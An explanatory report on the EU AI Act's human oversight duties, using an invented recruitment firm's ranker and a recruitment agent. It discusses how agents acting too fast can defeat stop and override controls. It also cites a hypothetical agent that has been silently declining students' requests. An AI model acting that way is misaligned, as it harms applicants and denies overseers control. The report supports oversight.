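# What Regulators Expect of the People Assigned to Oversee High-Risk AI

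## What is the human overseer of a high-risk AI system, and when do the duties begin?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, though large parts of it do not apply yet. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes few or no duties for most AI systems. High-risk AI systems fall between these two groups, and organisations may sell and use them only under strict rules. Examples include software that sorts job applications and an AI safety component in a surgical robot.

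Under Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign human oversight of it to natural persons. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, these people must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Article doesn't define any of these four conditions. The Act gives these people no title, so this report calls them overseers.

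To distinguish the roles, suppose a recruitment firm receives 1,200 job applications a day and uses an AI system to rank them by how well each applicant seems to fit the vacancy. The firm licenses the system from a software company, which sells it under its own name. Four of the firm's employees oversee the rankings, so each would have to look at 300 applications a day to cover them all.

The software company is the provider because it develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The recruitment firm is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The four employees are the overseers. An overseer has to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. The firm therefore cannot meet the duty by buying a second AI system to check the first, though it may give its overseers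 such a tool.

A deployer can also become a provider, sometimes without noticing. Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, lists the usual ways: putting its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, modifying that system substantially, or using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. So if the recruitment firm replaced the licensed ranker with an ordinary chatbot to sift CVs, the firm would probably take on a provider's design duties on top of its duties as a deployer.

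### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples that include CV-sorting software, exam scoring, and credit scoring that can lead to someone being denied a loan. A system in one of the eight areas is high-risk under Annex III only if its specific use is on the list, which is exhaustive until the Commission amends it.

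The second route covers products that EU safety law already regulates, under the acts listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. A system that monitors gas concentrations in an explosive atmosphere and commands a shutdown is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm. A system that times the closing of lift doors also counts, even if its only purpose is efficiency, because a malfunction could injure someone. Software that recommends music in a connected toy doesn't count, because it isn't meant to prevent harm and a malfunction wouldn't injure anyone.

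The firm's ranker is high-risk by the first route, under employment. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, its four human overseers do not change that, even though they can correct the ranking. Classification depends on what the provider intends the system to be used for, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification". One of the Commission's examples closely matches the invented firm: a tool scores and ranks candidates, and recruiters can review and override its recommendations. The tool is still high-risk because its scores remain a primary input to the decision.

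Human involvement may still help a provider show that an Annex III system's own task is minor enough to be exempt under Article 6(3). The exempt tasks are narrow procedural steps, improvements to work that a human has already finished, detection of departures from past decision patterns, and preparation for a later assessment. A ranker is unlikely to qualify, because the European Commission does not regard ranking as a narrow procedural step or treat the specific evaluation of a case as mere preparation. The exemption is also not available to any system that profiles people, and profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's performance at work.

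The Commission's position that having a human overseer does not remove an AI system's high-risk status is hard to fault. The duty to have an overseer follows from that status, so if having one removed the status, it would also remove the duty.

### How Articles 14 and 26 divide the work

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It also lists five things the design must enable an overseer to do, from understanding the system's limits to stopping it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where that is technically feasible, and can identify measures for the deployer to carry out. In the ranker, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows why an applicant placed 900th, with a control for moving that applicant up. For the deployer, the instructions for use might call for a trained recruiter to check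 a sample of low-ranked applications before any rejection goes out.

Article 26 applies once the deployer has the system. The recruitment firm must follow the instructions for use, assign the overseers, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the ranker poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. The firm can largely decide how to staff this work, because Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources when it implements the oversight measures "indicated by the provider". The Article sets no number of overseers, so whether four are enough depends on what "necessary support" turns out to mean.

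Oversight can fail on the software company's side or the firm's side, even when the other side looks fine. The software company could supply an excellent override control to a firm that gives nobody the time to use it. Or the firm could assign four experienced recruiters to a ranker that shows only a number for each applicant, which leaves them nothing to check except the application itself. It is less clear what happens when the provider's instructions contain almost nothing about oversight. Article 26(2) does not make the duty to assign people conditional on good instructions, so the better reading seems to be that the firm must still find competent overseers and work out for itself what they should do.

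People who write about oversight often distinguish between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. For the ranker, this means no applicant gets a rejection or an invitation until an overseer has dealt with that application. With a human on the loop, the system runs by default while a person monitors it and can intervene. The ranker might send out rejections every evening by itself while the overseers watch the overall results and halt it when something looks wrong. This scales much better than having a human in the loop, which takes more human time with every additional application, but any error that nobody notices reaches the applicant.

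Neither expression appears in Article 14 or Article 26. Article 14 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, which allows both arrangements. The duty to assign overseers is the same under both.

### When the duties begin

The duties have not begun yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start dates set in the original Act. The rules for Annex III systems, which include the firm's ranker, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for Annex I products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

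The lawmakers' explanation is that preparations were behind schedule. Member states had been slow to set up the national authorities, and the guidance and technical standards that tell companies how to comply were missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management at providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest, including any on oversight, were still in development.

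This is a better reason for delaying providers' duties than deployers'. A recruitment firm does not need a European standard to train four people. But deployers must also carry out measures that the provider has specified. If Article 26 alone had applied earlier, firms would have been waiting for instructions that providers did not yet have to write.

The delay left the duty itself unchanged. The list of amendments goes from Article 25 straight to Article 27, so Article 26(2) keeps its 2024 wording, and Article 14 was not amended either. The lawmakers did soften a separate, general duty to promote AI literacy among staff. However, Articles 14 and 26 no longer apply directly to machinery, which has moved to Section B of Annex I, where sectoral law governs. By August 2028 the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules. The provisions it must reflect there include the design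 requirements of Article 14 but not Article 26. The maker of a factory robot with a high-risk safety component will therefore have to supply a system that people can oversee, but the AI Act will not require the factory to assign anyone to oversee it.

For products that stay in Section A, such as medical devices and lifts, the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already protects people equally well. It can use this power to limit Article 14 but not Article 26, which requires a hospital to assign overseers.

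The Act also has an exception for older systems, which could matter more to the recruitment firm than the new date does. If a high-risk system was on the market before the rules start to apply, its operators, including deployers as well as providers, come under the Act only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council add in the recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, that this depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on the market. Later copies are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Read literally, this means that if the software company first sold its ranker in November 2027, the recruitment firm could buy a copy in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26(2).

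It is hard to guess how often that will happen, because vendors of ranking software tend to update their models. A recital of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". But the Act defines that term partly by what the provider foresaw in the initial conformity assessment, and an old system may never have had such an assessment. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design has changed.

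The Commission's classification guidelines are also unfinished. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, a month later than first planned. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor's blog, reports that the Commission means to adopt the final text by the end of the year, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but a provider that departs from them will want to document good reasons for doing so.

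Overseers and their employers have more to gain from the further guidelines that the European Commission announced in the general part of the draft, which are meant to help providers and deployers comply with their obligations. The amended Act now expressly includes Article 26 among the subjects that the Commission must cover, but it sets no deadline for that part, and there is no sign of a text so far. The guidelines that the Commission published for providers and deployers on 20 July 2026 concern the transparency duties that began to apply that August (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). With a year to go, the recruitment firm has to decide what competence, training, authority and support mean for its four overseers without guidance from the Commission on Article 26.

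## What must the overseer be able to do?

Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists five things that an overseer of a high-risk system must be able to do: understand its limits and notice problems, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants), interpret the output, override it, and stop the system. The wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page binds the provider, so the software company must supply the ranker in such a way that the recruitment firm's four overseers "are enabled" to do these things. The list doesn't oblige the overseers to do any of them, and a ranker could comply fully even if nobody monitored it. The firm is responsible under Article 26 for getting its overseers to use these abilities.

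Under Article 14(2), oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain once the provider has met the Act's other requirements. For a tool that ranks job applicants, these are mainly risks of discrimination and of unfairly shutting people out of jobs. They include risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a firm ranking executives with a tool designed to rank engineers.

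### How oversight measures reach the firm

Under Article 14(3), the provider may build oversight measures into the system, leave them for the deployer to carry out, or do both, but it must identify them before the sale. Any measure left to the deployer must be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". An instruction to reread all 1,200 applications every day would probably fail that test at a firm with four overseers. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to turn the Act's design requirements into 488 questions for providers of recruitment systems. One question is whether the deployer's oversight measures are feasible. Another is how much work the provider's guidelines for a drop in accuracy would create, and whether the provider has checked with the deployer that people can follow them.

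The firm gets all this information from the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. They must also include other information useful to an overseer, such as the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured in testing, circumstances that could lower that accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

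It is less clear whether the firm must then do everything the instructions prescribe. In its non-binding guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reads Article 14(3) as requiring the provider to supply the measures and the deployer to implement them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) disagree in *Regulating AI Agents*, arguing that the general duty to follow the instructions doesn't clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and that the monitoring duty in Article 26 requires only passive observation, plus suspension when a risk appears.

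That reading seems too generous to deployers. Article 26(1) requires them to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system as instructed, and the instructions must include the oversight measures. If the instructions require a check of 50 low-ranked applications before each batch of rejections, the firm could hardly skip the check and still be following them. Gardhouse and colleagues have a stronger case when the instructions are vague. An instruction to ensure suitable human review, for example, would leave the firm free to do very little.

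Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable the five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". This qualifier affects how far each ability has to go, but the provider can't drop oversight altogether, because the basic requirement in Article 14(1) has no such qualifier. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, tie the extent of each ability to the provider's risk assessment. On their reading, the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect, but it does when the other safeguards would leave the risk unacceptably high, for example because nobody can undo the result.

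If a recruiter will read the whole list, a tool that ranks applicants may need little more than a clear explanation and a way to change the order. If the same tool sends rejections by itself, the case for holding them until an overseer has looked is much stronger. One weakness of this approach is that the provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it is.

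### The five abilities at the recruitment firm

The overseers need more than an overall accuracy figure to understand the ranker's limits. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the instructions cover alphabets and document layouts, and what should happen to a CV from a group the provider never tested the system on. Suppose the provider tested the ranker only on CVs in the Latin alphabet and states this in the instructions. An overseer who notices that all the day's Greek CVs are near the bottom can take them out of the ranking, read them by hand and report the problem. Opening applications one at a time probably wouldn't reveal the pattern, because a single Greek CV in 1,100th place looks like an ordinary weak application. The provider should therefore also supply a view of the overall results, broken down by language or vacancy.

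The Act requires less on automation bias. The overseer must be able "to remain aware" of it, but need not be free of it. A provider that wants to do more than display a warning could add the forced-error mode AESIA suggests, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test its users. At the firm, this could mean occasionally placing an invented and plainly unqualified applicant in the top 20 to see whether the overseer objects. The applicant should be invented because a deliberate error about a real one could deprive someone of an interview. Punzi and colleagues mention interfaces that add friction or reveal information in stages. For example, the ranker might show the application first, and the rank only after the overseer has formed a view.

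It is difficult to tell whether any of this has worked. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of finding out. An auditor can tick a box to confirm that someone has told the overseer about automation bias, which is cheap but shows only that the conversation took place. The alternative is to test overseers by having them monitor the system for a set period and counting how many of its errors they catch. This takes expertise and money, and the result may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant.

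Interpreting the output is harder than it sounds when the output is a ranked list, because ranks don't show how far apart the applicants are. If the firm invites the top 60, the applicants in 60th and 61st place may have scores so close that the difference is meaningless. Punzi and colleagues ask providers how they tell deployers about such cases. An overseer who knows of the near-tie can read both applications instead of relying on the cut-off.

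The overseer also needs some idea of why the software ranked an applicant where it did. AESIA recommends explanations that go from the general to the particular, use language that suits the reader, and include counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have changed the result. For the applicant in 900th place, a counterfactual might be that a forklift licence would have raised the application to 150th. The overseer could then open the CV and find the licence on page two, where the software failed to read it.

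This works only if the explanation matches what the system computed. Punzi and colleagues caution that explanations from another company's general-purpose model may be unreliable. The software company may have trouble checking them, because the Act entitles it to only part of the technical documentation that the model's maker must prepare for the authorities. The overseer may then have a fluent explanation for the 900th place without being able to tell whether it gives the real reason.

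Once the overseer has found the licence, they must be able to act on it. The overseer may decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or may disregard, override or reverse its output, so a control that works only for a fixed list of exceptions would not be enough. The ranker should let overseers correct a misread CV, move an applicant, or set aside the ranking for a whole vacancy. If a rejection has already gone out, they also need a way to reopen the application. The provider can supply these controls, but the firm must give overseers the authority to use them.

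Punzi and colleagues also ask whether the system logs overrides and whether the provider uses them when it updates the system. If overseers have corrected the same misreading 40 times, the provider should know. They also ask whether the system can detect an uncertain case and decline to score it. The overseer would then have to judge that application without a score.

Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For the ranker, a safe state presumably means that no more rejections go out and that applications wait in a queue without missing a deadline. The provider also has to consider what happens to the cases the system has already processed. If the part of the software that reads CVs broke at ten and an overseer stopped the ranker at two, someone has to recheck four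 hours of rankings.

A way to stop the AI can be harder to design for a physical product. One of AESIA's worked examples is a smart insulin pump. The patient still needs insulin when the AI stops, so the safe state might be a preset dose instead of a complete shutdown.

AESIA considers that the powers to override and to stop determine the level of human oversight, and these powers are the easiest to demonstrate to an inspector. But in the forklift case, the overseer had no reason to override anything until the explanation showed the missing licence. A provider that supplies good controls but poor explanations has therefore given the overseer perhaps half of what they need.

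### Two people for a remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If a stadium lawfully uses such a system and it matches a visitor to someone on a list of banned fans, one guard's agreement is not enough to turn the visitor away. The word "separately" suggests that the second guard should compare the images afresh rather than countersign the first guard's conclusion.

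As elsewhere in Article 14, the provider has to make this possible through the measures it builds in or specifies. For instance, the system could withhold the instruction to act until two users have each logged a confirmation. The Article doesn't cover disagreement between the two. The natural reading is that the deployer may not act in that case, but a literal reading might allow the deployer to keep asking colleagues until a second one agrees, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

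The two-person requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception depends on a law, so a police force can't decide for itself that the requirement is disproportionate. Nannini and colleagues overlook this exception when they call the obligation absolute for biometric identification.

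The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's independent data protection authority, evidently dislikes it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of the automated decision making process*, a set of slides for a Council of Europe network on technology and justice, ends the text of the exception with three question marks and three exclamation marks in square brackets. The slides don't give a reason, but the likely objection is that the exception permits a weaker check where a mistake can do the most damage. A wrong match by the police or a border guard can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, while one at a stadium can spoil someone's evening. The exception also lets the level of protection differ between countries.

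The best defence of the exception is that an officer alone at a small border post may have no colleague to ask, and the search for a missing child may not be able to wait for one. This supports exempting urgent cases, but the exception as written can cover whole fields of public authority. The rest of Article 14 still applies. The Act also separately forbids law enforcement decisions with adverse legal effects that rest solely on such an identification, so at least one person has to be involved, although lawmakers wrote the two-person rule because they thought one was too few.

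### AI agents that take many steps quickly

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions on its own, using tools such as email and databases. Suppose the software company replaces the ranker with a recruitment agent that reads each application, questions the applicant by chat, scores the answers, books interviews and sends rejections. If the agent takes eight steps per application, it would take 9,600 steps a day, or 2,400 for each overseer. An overseer working eight hours without breaks would have 12 seconds per step.

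Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) fits such systems badly because it assumes that people can follow the system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse it. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has foreseen the event that should trigger it, which is difficult when an agent keeps meeting new situations. Rolling the agent back requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. According to the EDPS slides, the right to intervene "becomes theoretical" when decisions happen in milliseconds.

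AI agents weaken some of the five abilities more than others. A stop button can prevent an agent's next step, but it can't undo the rejections already sent. Overriding has the same problem. Interpreting the output is harder because it is a chain of actions, each of which may look harmless on its own. An overseer can remain aware of automation bias at any speed, but that awareness helps less when they have only 12 seconds to spend.

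Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that oversight has to begin before the agent acts. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, there is little point in having the agent. If she only reviews overall patterns, she may discover too late that it has been declining students' requests for supervision, each of which looked like a routine low-priority message.

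They propose that she specify a "normative agenda" in advance, setting out the rules, constraints and values the agent must work within and when it must hand a case back to her. Afterwards she inspects the record of what the agent did and revises the agenda for the next round. The recruitment firm's agenda might require the agent to hand her the case of any applicant who asks for a disability adjustment, and to pause a vacancy once it has rejected 95% of the applicants.

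Baum and colleagues map this scheme onto Article 14(4). Inspecting the agent's record helps the overseer understand and monitor the agent, and an agenda that includes reasons helps the overseer interpret what it did. The power to revise the agenda, together with tripwires outside the agent, helps the overseer override or stop it. The mapping omits automation bias, which is a real gap because a person who reads hundreds of tidy records a week could start approving them out of habit, much as with rankings. Baum and colleagues do acknowledge a related danger, that documented agendas and regular inspections could become a ritual that satisfies a regulator without changing anything.

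By default, they expect the deployer to write the agenda as part of its duties under Article 26, though a provider could supply a standard one. Writing an agenda carries a legal risk for the deployer, because it is unclear whether doing so could count as a substantial modification of the system, which would make the deployer a provider.

The main argument against moving oversight to an earlier stage comes from Article 14(1), which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems "during the period in which they are in use". Nannini and colleagues take this to mean that oversight must happen while the system is operating, and that providing for it in the design is not enough. They say an agent must ask for confirmation before taking an action that is irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk, because a review afterwards would not be sufficient. To let other work continue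 in the meantime, they suggest suspending only the steps that depend on that action. The firm's agent could hold one applicant's rejection for an overseer while it continued booking interviews with others.

The two positions are closer than they look. Baum and colleagues accept that Article 14 requires effective oversight even of agents, and they present the agenda as an addition to intervention at run time, since it settles in advance when the agent must call on a person. The agenda is limited by itself, because a condition for handing over a case covers only what its author foresaw. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the same problem about kill switches. Inspecting the record and revising the agenda may protect later applicants, but not those the agent has already turned away.

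For the recruitment agent, it seems sensible to rely on rules set in advance for steps that are easy to reverse, such as booking an interview, and to require a person's confirmation before each rejection. Overseers would then check only the rejections instead of all 9,600 steps. Rejections could still make up most of the 1,200 applications a day, because recruiters usually turn away many more people than they invite.

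Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet the conditions their scheme depends on. They think deployers should wait if effective oversight of a high-risk agent requires the agent to reliably follow an agenda and no available agent does. The Act leads to a similar conclusion, since Article 14 has no exception for systems that are too fast to oversee. A software company that can't make its recruitment agent overseeable would have to slow it down, give it fewer powers, or keep it off the EU market for this use.

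## What do competence, training, authority and support mean?

The provider supplies a system that people can oversee, and the deployer chooses those people. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that the European Commission's original proposal mentioned this requirement only in a recital, which is not binding. The Parliament and the Council wanted it in an Article, so they evidently meant it to be an enforceable duty.

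The provision does not specify what the four qualities are necessary for. The natural reading is that they are necessary for reducing risk, which Article 14(2) sets as the purpose of oversight. On that reading, an overseer of the ranker needs enough of each quality to notice and deal with unfair rejections at this particular firm. Recital 91, which explains the deployer's duties, supports this reading. It states that overseers need these qualities to do their task properly and that their competence includes adequate AI literacy.

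Sterz and colleagues give a fuller account, which sets four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer who meets all four is effective, and one who lacks any of them is not. Causal power means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Self-control means being able to decide on any available course of action and carry it out, which someone exhausted or too bored to concentrate cannot do. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests.

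How much knowledge is "enough" depends on the task. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness as deliberate. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report problems to the provider. Their account is still a useful check on Article 26(2). Competence and training serve epistemic access, authority gives causal power, and support can protect self-control, but no word in the Article corresponds to fitting intentions.

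The most detailed official advice comes from the EDPS. Its 2025 report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, builds on the four conditions and covers why oversight fails in practice and what organisations can do about it. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, turns much of the advice into items to tick off. The first part of the checklist applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect individuals, and the second applies to systems with overseers who have the power to intervene.

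Neither document binds the recruitment firm. The EDPS wrote the checklist so that EU institutions could assess themselves, and warns that it is not a formal compliance test. The report says it does not offer a legal interpretation. But the EDPS will also enforce the AI Act against EU institutions. It takes the place of the national authorities for those institutions under the Act's definitions, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reprints with the rest of the first chapter. An EU agency that ranks its own job applicants with AI would therefore be unwise to ignore the checklist.

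The firm answers to a national authority instead. The guide by AESIA, Spain's AI authority, deals more with the system than with the staff. The position of Spain's data protection agency is closer to what Article 26(2) requires. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) reports the agency's view that any assessment of human intervention must take account of the reviewers' qualifications and diligence. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, recommends the EDPS checklist to companies too. That seems sensible, as long as they don't treat a completed checklist as proof of compliance.

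### Who can be an overseer?

Overseers need not be employees. Article 4, on AI literacy, distinguishes an organisation's staff from other people who operate AI on its behalf, while Article 26(2) refers simply to natural persons. The firm could therefore engage two freelance recruiters. Signing a contract with a staffing agency would not be enough by itself, because an agency is not a natural person and the duty stays with the deployer.

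Outsourcing also makes the other conditions harder to meet. The EDPS gives the example of social media companies whose subcontractors have workers judge flagged posts within seconds, often without psychological support. A freelancer may be able to override the system but have good reasons not to if the firm pays per application and can end the contract at short notice.

An ordinary user of the system can also be its overseer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as a role, so a radiologist can use a diagnostic tool and oversee it at the same time. Sterz and colleagues see a danger in this. In their recruitment example, an HR manager must invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. The Act doesn't forbid the combination,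 and a small firm may have no alternative, but it can at least avoid paying its overseers a bonus for filling vacancies quickly.

A team can share the oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system performs over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In their example, AI scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. A hiring manager has a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors, a technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness.

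The word "necessary" suggests that each member of such a team needs only the competence, training, authority and support that their own part requires, so the technician need not be able to judge an applicant. The greater risk is a gap between the members' parts. Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in a hiring case and found that responsibility could become diffuse between two designated overseers, each of whom might leave a problem to the other.

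"Assign" implies a deliberate act. Under Gaube and colleagues' definition, oversight does not arise incidentally, and somebody has to designate and train people for it. A line in the staff handbook that makes every employee responsible for the careful use of AI would hardly be an assignment. But Article 26(2) does not require the firm to publish its overseers' names or report them to an authority. A rota should be enough, provided the firm can say who was overseeing the ranker at any given time.

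### Competence

Article 26(2) doesn't require a degree, a certificate or a minimum number of years in the job. The EDPS argues that some systems need an overseer with expertise in the field, such as radiology for a tool that looks for disease in MRI scans. The checklist includes a competency matrix, which sets out what each role involving a critical system requires, and periodic tests of how well overseers decide without the system's help.

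Such tests would be good evidence of competence, because expertise can fade. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice at the underlying task, so using a system may erode the expertise needed to oversee it. Every six months, the firm could give each overseer 20 old applications with the ranks hidden and check whether their choices still make sense.

It is harder to say what the overseer has to be competent in, because knowing the job does not guarantee understanding the system's output. Suppose one of the four has filled warehouse jobs for 20 years and can quickly recognise a good forklift driver, but believes that a score of 40 out of 100 means a weak applicant. According to the instructions for use, the score only compares an applicant with the others for the same vacancy, so a 40 may be excellent on a day with strong competition. She would correct a misread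 licence if she opened the applicant's CV, but she will seldom open the CV of someone she already thinks is weak.

The EDPS describes a similar problem in the Basque Country, where police and judges use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. They knew their own work, but reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the results and were unsure how much weight to give them. Some followed the tool's recommendations uncritically.

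Similarly, the recruiter is competent at recruitment but not yet at overseeing the ranker. She can't interpret its output correctly, which is one of the five abilities in Article 14(4). A few days of training would probably fix this. A data scientist who understands the scores but can't assess a CV would need much longer, which is a good reason to start with recruiters. The firm could also pair a recruiter with a data scientist, as long as the two talk to each other.

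### Training

Article 26(2) lists training separately from competence, so experience alone is probably not enough. A recruiter who has taught herself to use the firm's candidate-ranking system over two years may be competent, but the firm would struggle to show that she has the necessary training. The firm could argue that no course is "necessary" for someone who already knows everything in it. An authority might accept that argument if a test confirmed her knowledge.

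The EDPS sets out what training should cover at a minimum. The list is general, but it applies readily to the ranker:

| What the training should cover | What this could mean at the recruitment firm |
|---|---|
| How the system works and where its limits lie | Scores compare applicants for one vacancy, so a 70 for one job and a 60 for another have nothing to do with each other |
| Examples of failures, and how to respond | Thirty misranked applications, including a driver whose licence is on page two |
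| The procedures to follow | When to accept a rank, move an applicant or set the ranking aside, and what reasons to record |
| The tools for taking back control | How to reopen a rejection and how to halt the ranker |
| The aim of the human task | Whether rejecting a suitable applicant is worse than inviting an unsuitable one |
| Criteria for matters of judgement | How much a two-year career break should count |

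Examples of failures may well be the most valuable part of the training. The EDPS cites research showing that direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias. It also wants training to suit people with different levels of experience, so a new recruiter and one with 20 years' experience should not just get the same training.

Under the checklist, organisations test whether training has worked by planting errors, much as AESIA suggests, and recording how quickly and accurately overseers respond. Airport security uses a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and gives the screener immediate feedback. The EDPS recommends this method partly because it keeps people alert when real threats are rare.

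Training can also go out of date. Suppose the four overseers learn in March that the ranker often misses licences on the second page, and a new version in June reads second pages well but undervalues applicants with career breaks. Part of what the overseers learned is now wrong. The EDPS would have the firm re-evaluate its oversight protocol at every update, since a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. The wording of Article 26(2) supports this, because it requires overseers to "have" the necessary training, not just to have had it when they started. How large an update must be before retraining is due is a matter of judgement, and the firm will depend on the software company to explain what has changed.

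### The general literacy duty in Article 4

Article 4 contains a second, much weaker duty about what staff know. Since the July 2026 amendment, providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them. The amended text in Eduverse adds that providers and deployers need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that a stricter duty would not suit every type of organisation and would burden smaller companies in particular.

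The disclaimer that nobody has to guarantee anyone's AI literacy does not extend to Article 26(2). It covers "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4, and lawmakers left Article 26(2) unchanged in the same regulation that softened Article 4. So although recital 91 treats AI literacy as part of an overseer's competence, a deployer cannot rely on the disclaimer to argue that it only has to try to meet Article 26(2).

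The two duties also differ in whom they cover and what they require. Article 4 covers all AI systems and everyone who operates them, including a payroll clerk who drafts emails with a chatbot. The firm can meet this duty by inviting the clerk to a webinar, even if the clerk learns very little, but it can't assign the clerk to oversee the ranker on that basis. Article 26(2) applies to the few people the firm selects for oversight. If a candidate falls short, the firm can train them further or choose someone else.

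The Act defines AI literacy as what people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. An overseer may be AI-literate in this sense and still lack the competence to spot a wrong rank in a list of 1,200, so the firm should not treat the literacy in recital 91 as the whole of competence. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply with Article 4, and there is a risk that firms will copy them for their overseers because nothing better is available.

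Timing matters too, because Article 4 already applies, while Article 26(2) applies only from December 2027. In 2024, Levitina could write that the Act required firms to ensure their overseers' AI literacy. Until December 2027, Article 4's softer duty is the only one in the Act that the firm has to consider when deciding what its four overseers should know.

### Authority

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the formal power to change a job seeker's category, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to use that power. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

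Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a power that makes no real difference. Their examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. The Polish advisers whose offices banned overrides were in much the same position.

The checklist describes authority in terms that a firm could put in writing. The EDPS wants the task description to state explicitly that the overseer may override the system. It also wants a formal mechanism that lets overseers halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic problem. If a person disagrees with a system that assigns high confidence to its output, the firm should have a documented way to settle the matter, if necessary by taking it to senior management.

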